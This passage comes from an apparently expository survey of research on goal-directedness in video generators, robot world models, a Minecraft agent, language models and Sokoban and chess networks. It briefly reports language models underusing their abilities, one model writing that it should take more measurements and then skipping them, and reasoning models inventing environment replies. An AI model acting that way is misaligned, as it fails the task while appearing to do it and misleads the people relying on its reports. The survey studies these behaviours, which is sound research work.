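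Both figures are misleading by themselves. The first counts some cheating as success, because the ball can reach the goal by breaking through a wall. The second counts a legal but slightly longer route as a failure. Newman and colleagues accept any legal route, which seems the fairest test of whether a generator can solve a maze at all.

### Training on solutions

Video generators get much better at solving mazes when researchers train them on the task. Wan and colleagues further trained a five-billion-weight version of Wan2.2 on videos of correct solutions. On ordinary mazes, the model then reached the goal 76 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent, and followed the shortest route exactly 33 per cent of the time, up from zero. On three-dimensional mazes, it always reached the goal and followed the shortest route exactly 65 per cent of the time.

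The researchers argue that the model learned a general way of reasoning, but their results are mixed. A model trained only on easy irregular mazes, which have curved paths, also solved 54 per cent of the hard ones exactly. Training on one type of maze helped much less with other types, where no model found the exact route in more than 6 per cent of mazes. Changing the artwork could also undo the improvement. In mazes where the player must avoid traps, the trained model reached the goal every time with the original artwork but only 1.4 per cent of the time with another set. A model that had learned to plan routes in general should not have depended so heavily on how the traps looked.

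In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trace many of these failures to how generators produce videos. A generator that works on all the frames together can draw the solved puzzle at the end without a legal sequence of moves leading to it. The researchers instead trained a model to produce one short segment at a time, each depending on those before it, and to add a special final frame when the task is complete. They also concentrated training on very noisy videos, where the noise hides the next move and the network has to infer it.

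The last addition corrects individual mistakes. When a video fails, a checking program finds roughly where it went wrong, and the model tries again from a few steps earlier until an attempt succeeds. The model then learns to produce the successful move from the same noise that led to the bad one. Across puzzles and simulated robot tasks, the average success rate was 23.3 per cent with standard training on solutions and 83.8 per cent with the full method. A video counted as a success only if it reached the goal and every step obeyed the rules. The model also solved some puzzles larger than those it had trained on.

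These results suggest that ordinary generators plan poorly partly because of how developers train them, and that making them larger isn't the only way to improve their planning. To correct the model's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues keep only the new attempts that solve the puzzle, so the training signal, unlike that of ordinary generators, depends on an outcome. That outcome occurs only inside the generated video, but the trained model is closer to a policy than to a predictor of what cameras record.

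### The "internal agent" in Sora 2

In its September 2025 launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI wrote that the video generator's errors often appear to be "mistakes of the internal agent that Sora 2 is implicitly modeling". It also wrote that earlier generators would distort reality to satisfy a prompt. If a basketball player missed a shot, for example, the ball might jump into the hoop anyway, whereas in Sora 2 it bounces off the backboard.

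The remark most naturally refers to the basketball player. The generator represents someone who is trying to score and may fail, and it can do this without wanting the ball to go in. OpenAI gives no measurements to support the observation, but researchers could test it by asking for shots by a professional and by a small child, then checking whether the child misses more often and in the ways that children do. If so, the generator would be modelling the players' abilities as well as their aims.

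When a ball jumps into the hoop in a video from an earlier generator, OpenAI treats it as a failure of prediction, which a better model makes less often. A gift that slides towards an elf is a similar case, and in both a viewer could easily conclude that the model was determined to reach the goal. If OpenAI is right, better prediction should make this kind of apparent goal-seeking rarer.

### Competence without a preference

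A successful video shows that a generator can produce a solution, but a very low success rate has to be compared with a baseline before it counts as competence. If 1.8 per cent of videos solve a 10×10 maze, a person using a reliable program to check them would need to generate about 55 on average for each solution, and a program that moved the elf at random would occasionally succeed too. Better evidence of competence is that generators find narrow corridors and long detours far more often than they would if they only tended to walk straight ahead. Failures are also hard to interpret, since a longer video or a different drawing of the maze might have led to a solution.

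None of this indicates that a generator prefers solved mazes. The person who writes the prompt supplies the goal, and the scoring program selects which attempts to keep. As with PlaNet's predictor, someone could use the same generator for a different goal, here by reversing the scores to select videos in which the elf wandered away from the gift. The seed can determine whether an attempt succeeds, and nothing from one video carries over to the next unless someone supplies it as a starting frame.

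Generators also tend to keep the elf moving after it reaches the gift. In easy mazes, it often then walks into a lake, because the generator still has to fill the rest of the five-second video. Newman and colleagues ignore anything that happens after the elf first reaches the gift, which makes sense for measuring competence. But the rest of the video would also matter to a system whose goal was for the elf to be safe beside the gift.

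A more direct test would use the same maze but ask for a video in which the elf stays away from the gift. If the gift still slid towards the elf, the prompt could not explain it. But the generator might only have learned that characters in videos usually get what they are near. To distinguish that habit from a preference, researchers would have to block the usual way of producing the result and show that the generator kept producing it in other ways, even in scenes where recorded footage would rarely end like that.

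## Turning a video model into an agent

Before a video model can act, something has to turn its predictions into commands for a robot's motors or a game's controls, and something has to determine which future to aim for. Engineers can now build the link to the controls with very little data. One system used 62 hours of robot recordings, and another used about 140 hours of unrewarded practice in a video game. People supplied the goal in both systems.

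### From watching video to moving a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a robot controller in two stages. They first trained a video encoder with one billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video and a million photographs. The training program hid parts of each clip, and the network had to predict an encoded version of those parts instead of their pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. At this stage, V-JEPA 2 is a perception model in the strict sense.

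The encoder has no way to act, but its outputs already contain some information about what people are about to do. The researchers trained a small program to predict a cook's next action from these outputs, and tested it on kitchen footage that stopped one second before the action. With a 300-million-weight encoder, the correct action was among the program's top five guesses 32.7 per cent of the time, averaged over the types of action. Using a larger encoder, with a billion weights, raised this to 38.0 per cent.

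For the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million weights. The training data was just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. Each frame came with seven numbers for the arm's position, orientation and grip, and the change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. The predictor learned to compute the encoding of the next frame from the encoded scene, the arm's state and an action. Assran and colleagues call this video "unlabeled" because it came with no rewards and no record of what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded. However, the predictor still had a record of the robot's movements from the arm positions.

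### The control loop and its goal

The new predictor, called V-JEPA 2-AC, is a world model, so it doesn't choose actions. A separate planning program uses it as follows:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the result they want, and the encoder turns it into a list of about 360,000 numbers, z_goal.
2. A camera photographs the scene as it is now, and the encoder turns this picture into another list, z. The robot also reports the state of its arm, s.
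3. The planner proposes 800 random actions.
4. For each action a, the predictor P returns the encoding it expects the scene to have afterwards.
5. The planner measures how far each predicted encoding is from z_goal. It proposes new actions close to the best ones and repeats this for 10 rounds.
6. The robot carries out the resulting action, and the process starts again from step 2 with a new picture.

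The score that the planner tries to make small in step 5 is

‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

which adds up the differences between the two lists. The goal enters only through z_goal. If someone replaces a photograph of a cup on a plate with one of the same cup beside the plate, the robot will try to put it there instead, and no weight in either network changes. The whole loop is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, because it keeps choosing movements that bring the scene closer to the photograph, and each new picture allows it to correct earlier mistakes. The encoder and the predictor inside it have no more preference for that photograph than for any other.

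The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to actions and that other researchers had trained on more than a million robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
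| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each laboratory ran only 10 trials of each task, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the advantage over Octo on objects is large.

The system did very little planning to achieve this. The method allows for whole sequences of actions, but in these tests the planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the hand by at most about 13 centimetres. It picked the movement that would make the scene look most like the photograph. That works for moving the hand to a visible position but works badly for moving a cup, because the robot first has to get the cup, which may not make the scene look any more like a picture of the cup in its new place. For these tasks, people therefore did most of the planning by supplying three photographs, which showed the cup in the robot's grip,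 near its destination and in place. The program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps.

A larger model trained on more video did worse in the same loop. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator with seven billion weights and 20 million hours of training video, to the same robot data. It reached positions in 80 per cent of trials but never picked up an object and put it elsewhere. Because generating video is slow, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cosmos, because the researchers let it consider only 80 actions per round.

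### How far ahead the planner can aim

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) examined how distant a goal this kind of planner can handle. They built world models on five frozen encoders, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and tested them mainly on simulated robot tasks such as opening drawers. Their planner normally predicted five steps ahead.

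To measure the planning range, the researchers took a moment from an expert's successful run and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The world model predicted where each sequence would lead, and a program ranked the sequences by how close the predicted result was to a later image from the expert's run. The range is the largest number of steps ahead that image could be with the expert's actions still beating at least 90 per cent of the random ones on average. It was between five and ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the tasks took the expert 16 to 53 steps.

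A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions but did not extend the planner's range. Training on longer sequences helped only up to about five steps. The researchers then replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which predicts the result of every action correctly. The planner succeeded 92 per cent of the time with a target five steps away and 41 per cent of the time with a target 20 steps away, compared with 40 per cent at 20 steps using the learned predictor.

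The problem is that the planner scores future positions by how close they are to the target. If it looks only five steps ahead and the target is 20 steps away, it favors whichever position is closest to the target after five steps. A robot that has to move its hand around an object before gripping it will seem to be going the wrong way, much as the elf had to walk away from a nearby gift to get around a lake. Perfect knowledge of each action's consequences doesn't fix this, because the planner's search ends before the detour brings the hand closer to the target.

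Alrasheed and colleagues tried several ways of helping the planner on complete tasks with distant goals:

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step predictions, with no new images after the start | 23% |
| Five-step predictions, with a new image after every step | 30% |
| Thirty-step predictions, with the same computing budget | 47% |
| Thirty-step predictions, with six times the computation | 52% |
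| Five-step predictions towards subgoals five steps away | 76% |

Looking ahead as far as the goal extends the range, so the limit is not a fixed property of world models. Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode, so the expert had already solved the task. The world model still contributed a great deal, since an untrained predictor given the same subgoals in a related comparison succeeded less than one per cent of the time.

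A policy can also narrow the search. π₀ is a robot policy that takes images and written instructions. When it proposed eight action sequences at each step and a world model chose among them, the success rate rose from 65 to 77 per cent, again with subgoals from an expert. On tasks with new objects or movements, π₀ rarely proposed anything useful, and the success rate stayed near zero with or without the world model.

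These systems can work out how to reach a nearby state, but they need someone to specify the intermediate states on the way to a more distant goal. A video generator might be able to supply them. If it has been trained on enough videos of people building tables, it can show what the next few seconds of building one should look like, and each generated frame is a subgoal only a moment away.

### Two predictors that together make a policy

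Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, built an agent called Mirror on this principle. Let *h* be everything the agent has seen so far, *l* a description of the task, *o* the next thing it will see and *a* its next action. Mirror splits the behaviour of an agent into two parts:

p(o, a | h, l) = p(o | h, l) × p(a | h, o)

The first factor is a video planner, which generates what should happen next in a video of someone doing the task. The other is a video-to-action model, which estimates what action would turn the present view into the generated one. A more traditional agent splits the same quantity into a world model and a policy:

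p(o, a | h, l) = p(o | h, a) × π(a | h, l)

The task description *l* appears in a different place in the two formulas. In the traditional agent, it goes to the policy, which developers usually have to train with actions or rewards. In Mirror, it goes to the video planner, which can learn from ordinary recordings. The video-to-action model never receives the task. It needs to know only that pressing a certain key moves the view to the left, whether the player is looking for a cave or running from a monster. (This assumes that once we know what the agent will see next, the task tells us nothing more about the action.)

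Both parts of Mirror are therefore predictors. The agent predicts what a person with the given task would do and then does it. People turn language models into agents in much the same way.

### Learning the controls by playing

Earlier systems of this kind needed many hours of recordings in which people's actions were known. Mirror's video-to-action model starts with random weights and learns from its own play:

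1. The video planner receives the frames so far and generates a short continuation.
2. The video-to-action model estimates which keys and mouse movements would produce it.
3. The program adds some random noise to this estimate and executes the result in the game.
4. It stores the action together with what actually happened.
5. Training adjusts the video-to-action model so that it predicts the stored action from the frames before and after it.
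6. The process repeats, with the planner always starting from wherever the agent has ended up.

Suppose the plan shows the player turning towards a tree, but the untrained model makes the player jump. The attempt fails, but the stored example correctly records which key produces a jump, so it is as valid for training as a success. As the model learns the controls, the agent follows the plans further and reaches new situations, providing examples that random play would almost never produce.

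The noise matters when the agent tries something it has never done, such as mining a block. The planner keeps generating a video in which the block breaks, and the agent stays in front of the block, trying slightly different actions until one works. The program stores that success, and the model can learn from it in the next round of training. Repeated predictions of the same next step, combined with random variation in the actions, produce behavior that an observer might well describe as persistence.

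No step in this training rewards an outcome. The video planner's weights stay fixed during play, and the loss for the video-to-action model measures only how well it identifies past actions. The agent influences its own data, but training treats that data as given, so the gradient contains only the accuracy term. Yet Mirror becomes better at bringing about particular results. The lack of reward for outcomes is therefore a reason to doubt that a predictor has goals of its own, but people can still assemble predictors into a system that pursues the goals they give it.

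### What Mirror achieved in Minecraft

Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror mainly in Minecraft, a game where players explore a world of blocks, gather materials and craft tools. The agent acted 20 times a second, choosing mouse movements and from more than 4,000 key combinations. The video planner was an Nvidia model with 14 billion weights, which the researchers trained further on 2,946 hours of people playing the game.

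One set of tests came from a competition with deliberately vague tasks, such as making a beautiful waterfall and taking a good picture of it. Such tasks are hard to write a reward for, but people can demonstrate them. The researchers trained the planner further on videos of each task and trained the video-to-action model on five hours of play.

| Task | Mirror | Best earlier learned system | People |
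|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 82% | 64% | 95% |
| Make a waterfall | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| Build an animal pen | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Build a village house | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The AI systems' percentages are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that each system made only 11 or 22 attempts per task. The waterfall result is impressive for an agent with no rewards or recorded actions, but it failed just as clearly on the building tasks.

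The other main test was to obtain a diamond, starting with nothing. This requires chopping wood, making a wooden pickaxe, using it to mine stone for a better one, smelting iron, and digging deep underground. After about 140 hours of play, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7 per cent of hour-long episodes and an iron pickaxe in 15.6 per cent. Dreamer V3, a reinforcement learning agent, made an iron pickaxe in 1.7 per cent of episodes after the same amount of play, even though it received rewards and played a simplified version of the game. Dreamer's episodes were also shorter, but Mirror still did much better when the researchers matched the rules.

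Mirror found no diamonds this way. It found them in 5.5 per cent of episodes when the researchers instead trained the video-to-action model on about 3,000 hours of human play with recorded key presses and mouse movements. The previous best system of this type found them in 0.7 per cent.

To find out what limited the self-taught agent, Ryu and colleagues replaced the video planner with an expert policy that played ahead in a copy of the game. The video-to-action model saw the resulting frames but not the expert's actions. After about 80 hours of play, the agent obtained diamonds, so the method for learning the controls was good enough and the generated plans were the weaker part. Ryu and colleagues describe Mirror as a bet that video models will continue to scale, because a better planner could make the agent more capable without extra recordings of actions. The experiment supports this bet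 only indirectly, because the replacement planner was a policy that others had trained with reinforcement learning, not a larger video model.

### Where Mirror's purposes came from

Mirror learned how to make a pickaxe by watching video that had no action labels. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can pick up useful knowledge of long tasks by watching. But the people in the videos had goals. They chopped wood to make tools, and they recorded themselves making waterfalls because the competition had asked for them, so a model that predicts such footage will predict purposeful behaviour.

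The researchers also set the task from outside, in detail for the diamond test. They trained the planner on sections of human play paired with written descriptions of the current subgoal. During play, a hand-written program checked the agent's inventory and health and whether a menu was open, then chose the next description. Once the agent had enough wood, for instance, the program could have the planner show a tool being made. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could not cover an hour-long task without this help. The video planner could handle tasks of three to five minutes by itself, which is much longer than anything in the robot experiments but much shorter than getting a diamond requires.

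Changing the text changes what the agent does. In two unfamiliar Minecraft worlds, the researchers gave the planner simple instructions such as "chop down the tree" or "dig into the ground", with no extra training. The self-taught agent succeeded in 64 per cent of trials over 10 tasks. An agent whose video-to-action model had learned only from random movements still succeeded in 42 per cent. These results don't suggest that the system favoured one task over another when the text changed.

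In one experiment, the agent's own history affected what it tried. The researchers placed it in the middle of a lava lake, where most attempts to leave end in death and a return to the starting point. When they cleared the planner's record of earlier frames after each death, the agent escaped 3 per cent of the time. When they kept the record, it escaped more often, and its attempts began to favour particular directions. A perception model that handles each image separately has no such record to draw on. The agent's planner is probably still just predicting, since a player who has just died going one way will often try another, and a planner with access to the earlier attempts should predict this. But the agent does change its approach after failing, and engineers produced this behaviour just by giving the model more of the earlier frames.

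### What watching teaches, and what it leaves out

Mirror's planner and V-JEPA 2 both learned from video, and a model trained only on still images would be much harder to turn into an agent. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a small probe could estimate a robot's actions from an encoder's outputs for consecutive frames. The measure, R², is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average action. V-JEPA 2 scored 0.40 without any training on actions, while two encoders trained on still images scored about zero.

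They then trained the encoders further to identify the action between two frames. V-JEPA 2 rose to 0.84, but the image encoders reached only about 0.17. In a separate run with the actions shuffled so that they no longer matched the video, V-JEPA 2 scored only 0.18. It had learned a lot about movement from video, but it needed correctly matched actions to make full use of that. Its advantage over the image encoders was smaller in another set of simulated tasks, where the scenery never changed. Better scores at identifying actions also did not clearly make robot policies more successful overall, so they are only a rough guide to control.

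In *XPACE* (2026), XPENG Robotics measured more directly how much training on video helps with later control. The company further trained a video model to predict video, mainly of people handling objects, with no action labels. It saved copies at several stages and trained each on actions in the same way. Compared with a copy trained on none of the extra video, the error in predicting recorded actions was 8.1 per cent lower after an eighth of it and 12.5 per cent lower after all of it.

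Most of the gain therefore came early, and the total is modest. The starting model had already been trained on a lot of video, so the experiment measures only the value of additional video. The copies trained on more video also received more computation. A lower prediction error does not always mean that a robot completes more tasks, but XPENG's humanoid robot did do better with broader training. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts to put a banana in a basket, compared with 50 per cent for a version trained only on robot data. The broader training included recordings of people's hand movements as well as plain video, so video alone may not explain this improvement. The robot also stacked bowls in 15 of 20 attempts, although only people had demonstrated that task.

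A more ambitious approach is to learn the actions themselves from video. In *CLAW*, Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress the change between two frames into a short code and another to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code could end up containing a copy of the later frame, so they penalised the first network whenever the code alone was enough to predict that frame. The resulting code mostly describes the movement, and similar movements get similar codes even in scenes that look different.

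A network can have a consistent code for "the hand moves left" without containing any information about which motor signal moves the hand left, so these codes can't control a robot on their own. To control one, Ayalew and colleagues had to look up the most similar code in a small set of videos with recorded actions. In simulation, the system pushed an object to its target 64 per cent of the time and opened a sliding door 23 per cent of the time, while random actions never did either.

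Ayalew and colleagues also point out a more basic limit of learning by watching. Their model learns what changes look like, but not which changes the environment permits. Such a model might show a locked drawer sliding open because nearly every drawer in its videos did. They think fixing this will probably require interaction. Mirror's self-play partly solves this, since its video-to-action model learns only from what actually happened in the game. But its planner does not learn from play, so it could still generate an impossible step. Some actions also leave no visible trace, and Ryu and colleagues expect those to require a small amount of recorded action data.

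### How small the added step has become

V-JEPA 2-AC used 62 hours of robot video, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video in its encoder's earlier training. Mirror's 140 hours of play needed no human operator. When conversion takes this little data and human labor, the argument that people will turn useful tools into agents applies to video models as well as to language models.

Building these agents took more work than the hours of data suggest. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked, and people photographed the intermediate goals. Ryu and colleagues wrote a program to divide the search for diamonds into stages. The resulting agents can only move objects on a table or play one game. None of the experiments produced an agent that could write, persuade or handle an unfamiliar environment for hours.

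Most of the added data teaches the system how commands change what the camera sees. This knowledge is specific to a particular body or set of controls, but it is the same for every goal. The goal takes almost no data, only a photograph or a line of text, yet it determines what the rest of the system is used for. Making the video model larger can improve its predictions, but none of these experiments showed that it supplied a goal.

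Ryu and colleagues expect models that handle both images and language to replace their hand-written program and choose the subgoals. A person would then set only the overall task. The model choosing the subgoals would have its own post-training, and whether the agent kept to its task would depend on that model at least as much as on the video model.

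## How goal-directedness is measured in systems trained to act

The robot arm and the Minecraft agent worked towards whatever goal people gave them, but neither experiment measured how fully the system used its abilities to reach that goal. Other researchers have tried to measure this in language models, and some have found plans inside networks that learned to solve puzzles or play chess. Goal-directedness should be easiest to find in systems like these, so they give us a standard for judging perception models.

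### Comparing performance with ability

To separate goal-directedness from skill, Everitt and colleagues compare what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

Here R is the total reward on the task, and E is its expected value. The system's policy is π, while π₀ chooses actions uniformly at random. The system's level of ability at the relevant skills is c, and π* is the policy with the highest expected reward among policies at that level.

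Suppose a system would succeed 20 per cent of the time by playing at random and 80 per cent of the time by using its full ability, and it actually succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Its score is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 0.75. A weaker system that succeeds half the time scores 1 if that is the best it could do. A system that does worse than random play has a negative score, and a score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the system's ability.

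Nobody can observe π* directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent. Averaging nine measurements of a 9-centimetre block reduces the typical error from about 0.9 centimetres to about 0.3.

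The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then run a simulation that adds errors of this size to the real heights, and calculate how tall a tower made from the two seemingly tallest blocks would be. This is the height to expect if the model measures as carefully during the larger task as it did when measuring was its only task.

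Three other tasks follow the same design. In one, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible. In another, it also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts it. The hardest task combines everything, so the model has to measure, plan and build.

### What language models did with the blocks

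Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, even in tasks with only three to five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so.

The models often measured too little, and every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. The larger task's length did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers that someone else had specified, but when it also had to choose the towers, it did no better than models that were worse at building.

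When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved a little but still fell short of what the simulation predicted. The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, and the ranking roughly matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is weak, because they tested only eight models with one set of blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of settings.

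The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may therefore stop measuring early, even if that makes its answer less accurate. The score would count this as a lack of goal-directedness, although one could equally say the model was pursuing another goal. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model has goals of its own.

All eight models are now well out of date. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies.

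### A newer model in altered mazes

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a newer reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a whole maze as text and moved towards a goal square one step at a time. The researchers compared each move with the best possible one and also examined the network's internal activity. They did not use Everitt and colleagues' formula, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

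If the model was heading for the goal, superficial changes to the maze shouldn't have affected its performance. The researchers rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, although the model did worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls.

Then they added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up 17 per cent of the time. It rarely made a bad move in these mazes, but three-quarters of those moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

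Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only these runs might conclude that it wanted keys. Because the habit persists when it serves no purpose, it looks more like a learned association than a second goal, but the experiment can't fully distinguish the two.

To find out what the model encoded about each maze, the researchers trained probes to identify the contents of every square from the network's activity. A small neural network used as a probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, while a linear probe was right 39 per cent of the time on mazes of 11×11 squares. The resulting maps usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions, but showed walls poorly.

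These maps can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of effort. If the model moves left because it represents the goal in slightly the wrong place, the move is wrong in the real maze but right on the recovered map. On average, 58 per cent of the model's bad moves were right on the recovered map. But in an open maze two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some bad moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. Across all its moves, the model's choices also fitted the real maze more often than they fitted the maps. The maps therefore explain some of its mistakes, though probably fewer than 58 per cent.

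Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once from the model's activity. It got the next move right 42 per cent of the time using activity from before the model reasoned about the maze, and 66 per cent using activity from afterwards. With activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in only 7 per cent of mazes. Random guessing would do so in 0.1 per cent, but a probe that had learned only that routes tend to continue in the same direction would also beat random guessing.

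A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the model used what their probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the network's activity with activity from a maze in which the model or its goal was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had worked, had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the network reads the maze or just before it answers. Replacing everything the network has computed about a maze is similar to showing it another maze, so the result doesn't establish that the recovered plans guided the model's moves.

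### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

The evidence that a plan guides behaviour is much stronger for a small network that plays Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the original version with reinforcement learning. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for moving a box off again and a small amount for every step. It had a memory that it updated several times before each move, but no separate world model and no planning program. It eventually solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels.

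Guez and colleagues looked for evidence of planning in the network's behaviour rather than inside the network. They argued that a system that plans should do better with more time to compute. When they made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, its success on harder levels rose by about 5 per cent.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the internal activity of a network of the same type. For each square of the board, the probe predicted the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off that square. It did far better with the network's activity than with the board alone. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

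As the network computed, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers gave the network extra time.

Bush and colleagues then edited the network's plan. They built levels with a short path and a long one, and the network normally sent the player along the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the network's activity at squares on the short path, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long path. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the player took the long path and solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time. Random patterns of similar strength had this effect 27.8 per cent of the time. In a similar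 test with a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

These edits counted as successes only if the player still finished the level, so the successful ones changed the route but not the outcome. The researchers found a plan that controls behaviour, but not a separate representation of the goal that they could replace with another.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network with 1.29 million weights, using difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the plan for a box changed its direction as intended in 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82 per cent when redirecting the box in any of the three other directions counted as a success, because edits tended to fail when the new push would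 obviously get the box stuck.

When the interference stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This kind of persistence fits the behavioural definition of a goal, and the network had about a twentieth as many weights as ResNet-50.

The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Its plan changed 60 per cent faster during these detours than at other times, which suggests they gave it extra time to compute. The network loses points for each wasted step, but reinforcement learning can still favour these steps because it gives them some of the credit when the network later solves the level.

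The two groups disagree about how the plan forms. Bush and colleagues think it closely resembles a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares complete plans and picks the one with the highest value, though they have low confidence in this negative result. The network might instead start with one rough plan and keep repairing it. This matters for the argument about learned optimisers, because an optimiser has to search among alternatives using an objective of its own. The network clearly has a plan, but nobody has yet shown that it has such an objective.

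### Look-ahead in a chess network

A network that plays chess is a closer comparison for a perception model. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program, and several groups have studied the network on its own. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies a version with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It takes in a single position and returns a probability for every legal move. An image classifier has a similar interface, taking in a picture and returning a probability for each category.

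Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chess-playing neural network looks ahead to later moves when it chooses the next one (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). They used puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without looking ahead. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position and ran the network on both. They copied the network's internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move.

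This made little difference for most squares, but it had an unusually large effect for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Information about that later move was therefore influencing the current choice. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that identified the later move with 92 per cent accuracy in such puzzles, and they found parts of the network that carry information from its square back to the square of the first move. They could not explain why the squares of the opponent's reply mattered less.

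Look-ahead does not always determine what the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles that the network seems to solve in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final answer. It concludes that look-ahead still operates in these cases, but other learned habits override it. So finding a planning mechanism inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

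The result is more relevant to perception because this network, like a classifier, learns by matching targets. In engines of this type, the network and the search program play games together, and training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search preferred and who won. The result suggests that learning to predict can produce look-ahead if the right answers depend on looking ahead. But these answers came from a program that was searching for ways to win. Labels on photographs contain no comparable information about planning, though video of people carrying out plans contains some.

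### Goals in the system or in the description

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, challenges the whole project of measuring goals. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its goal might be that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. Each of these goals fits what the mouse did, and someone can always propose a more detailed goal that fits equally well.

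Examining a system's internals may not reveal its goal. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and a system can be directed towards a goal without representing it in full. To illustrate the problem, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance.

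This experiment is weaker than the argument behind it, because it is very hard to learn what separately trained networks do by comparing their raw weights. Bush and colleagues instead studied the activity of one network as it played, and could predict and change its moves.

The best reply to the argument is that researchers can test two descriptions against each other whenever they predict different behaviour. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things, they could put white cheese at one end of the maze and yellow soap at the other. Arghal and colleagues did something similar when they removed the door but left the key. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but many make no practical difference. For example, someone who needs to know whether a system will resist being switched off doesn't need to know every detail of why.

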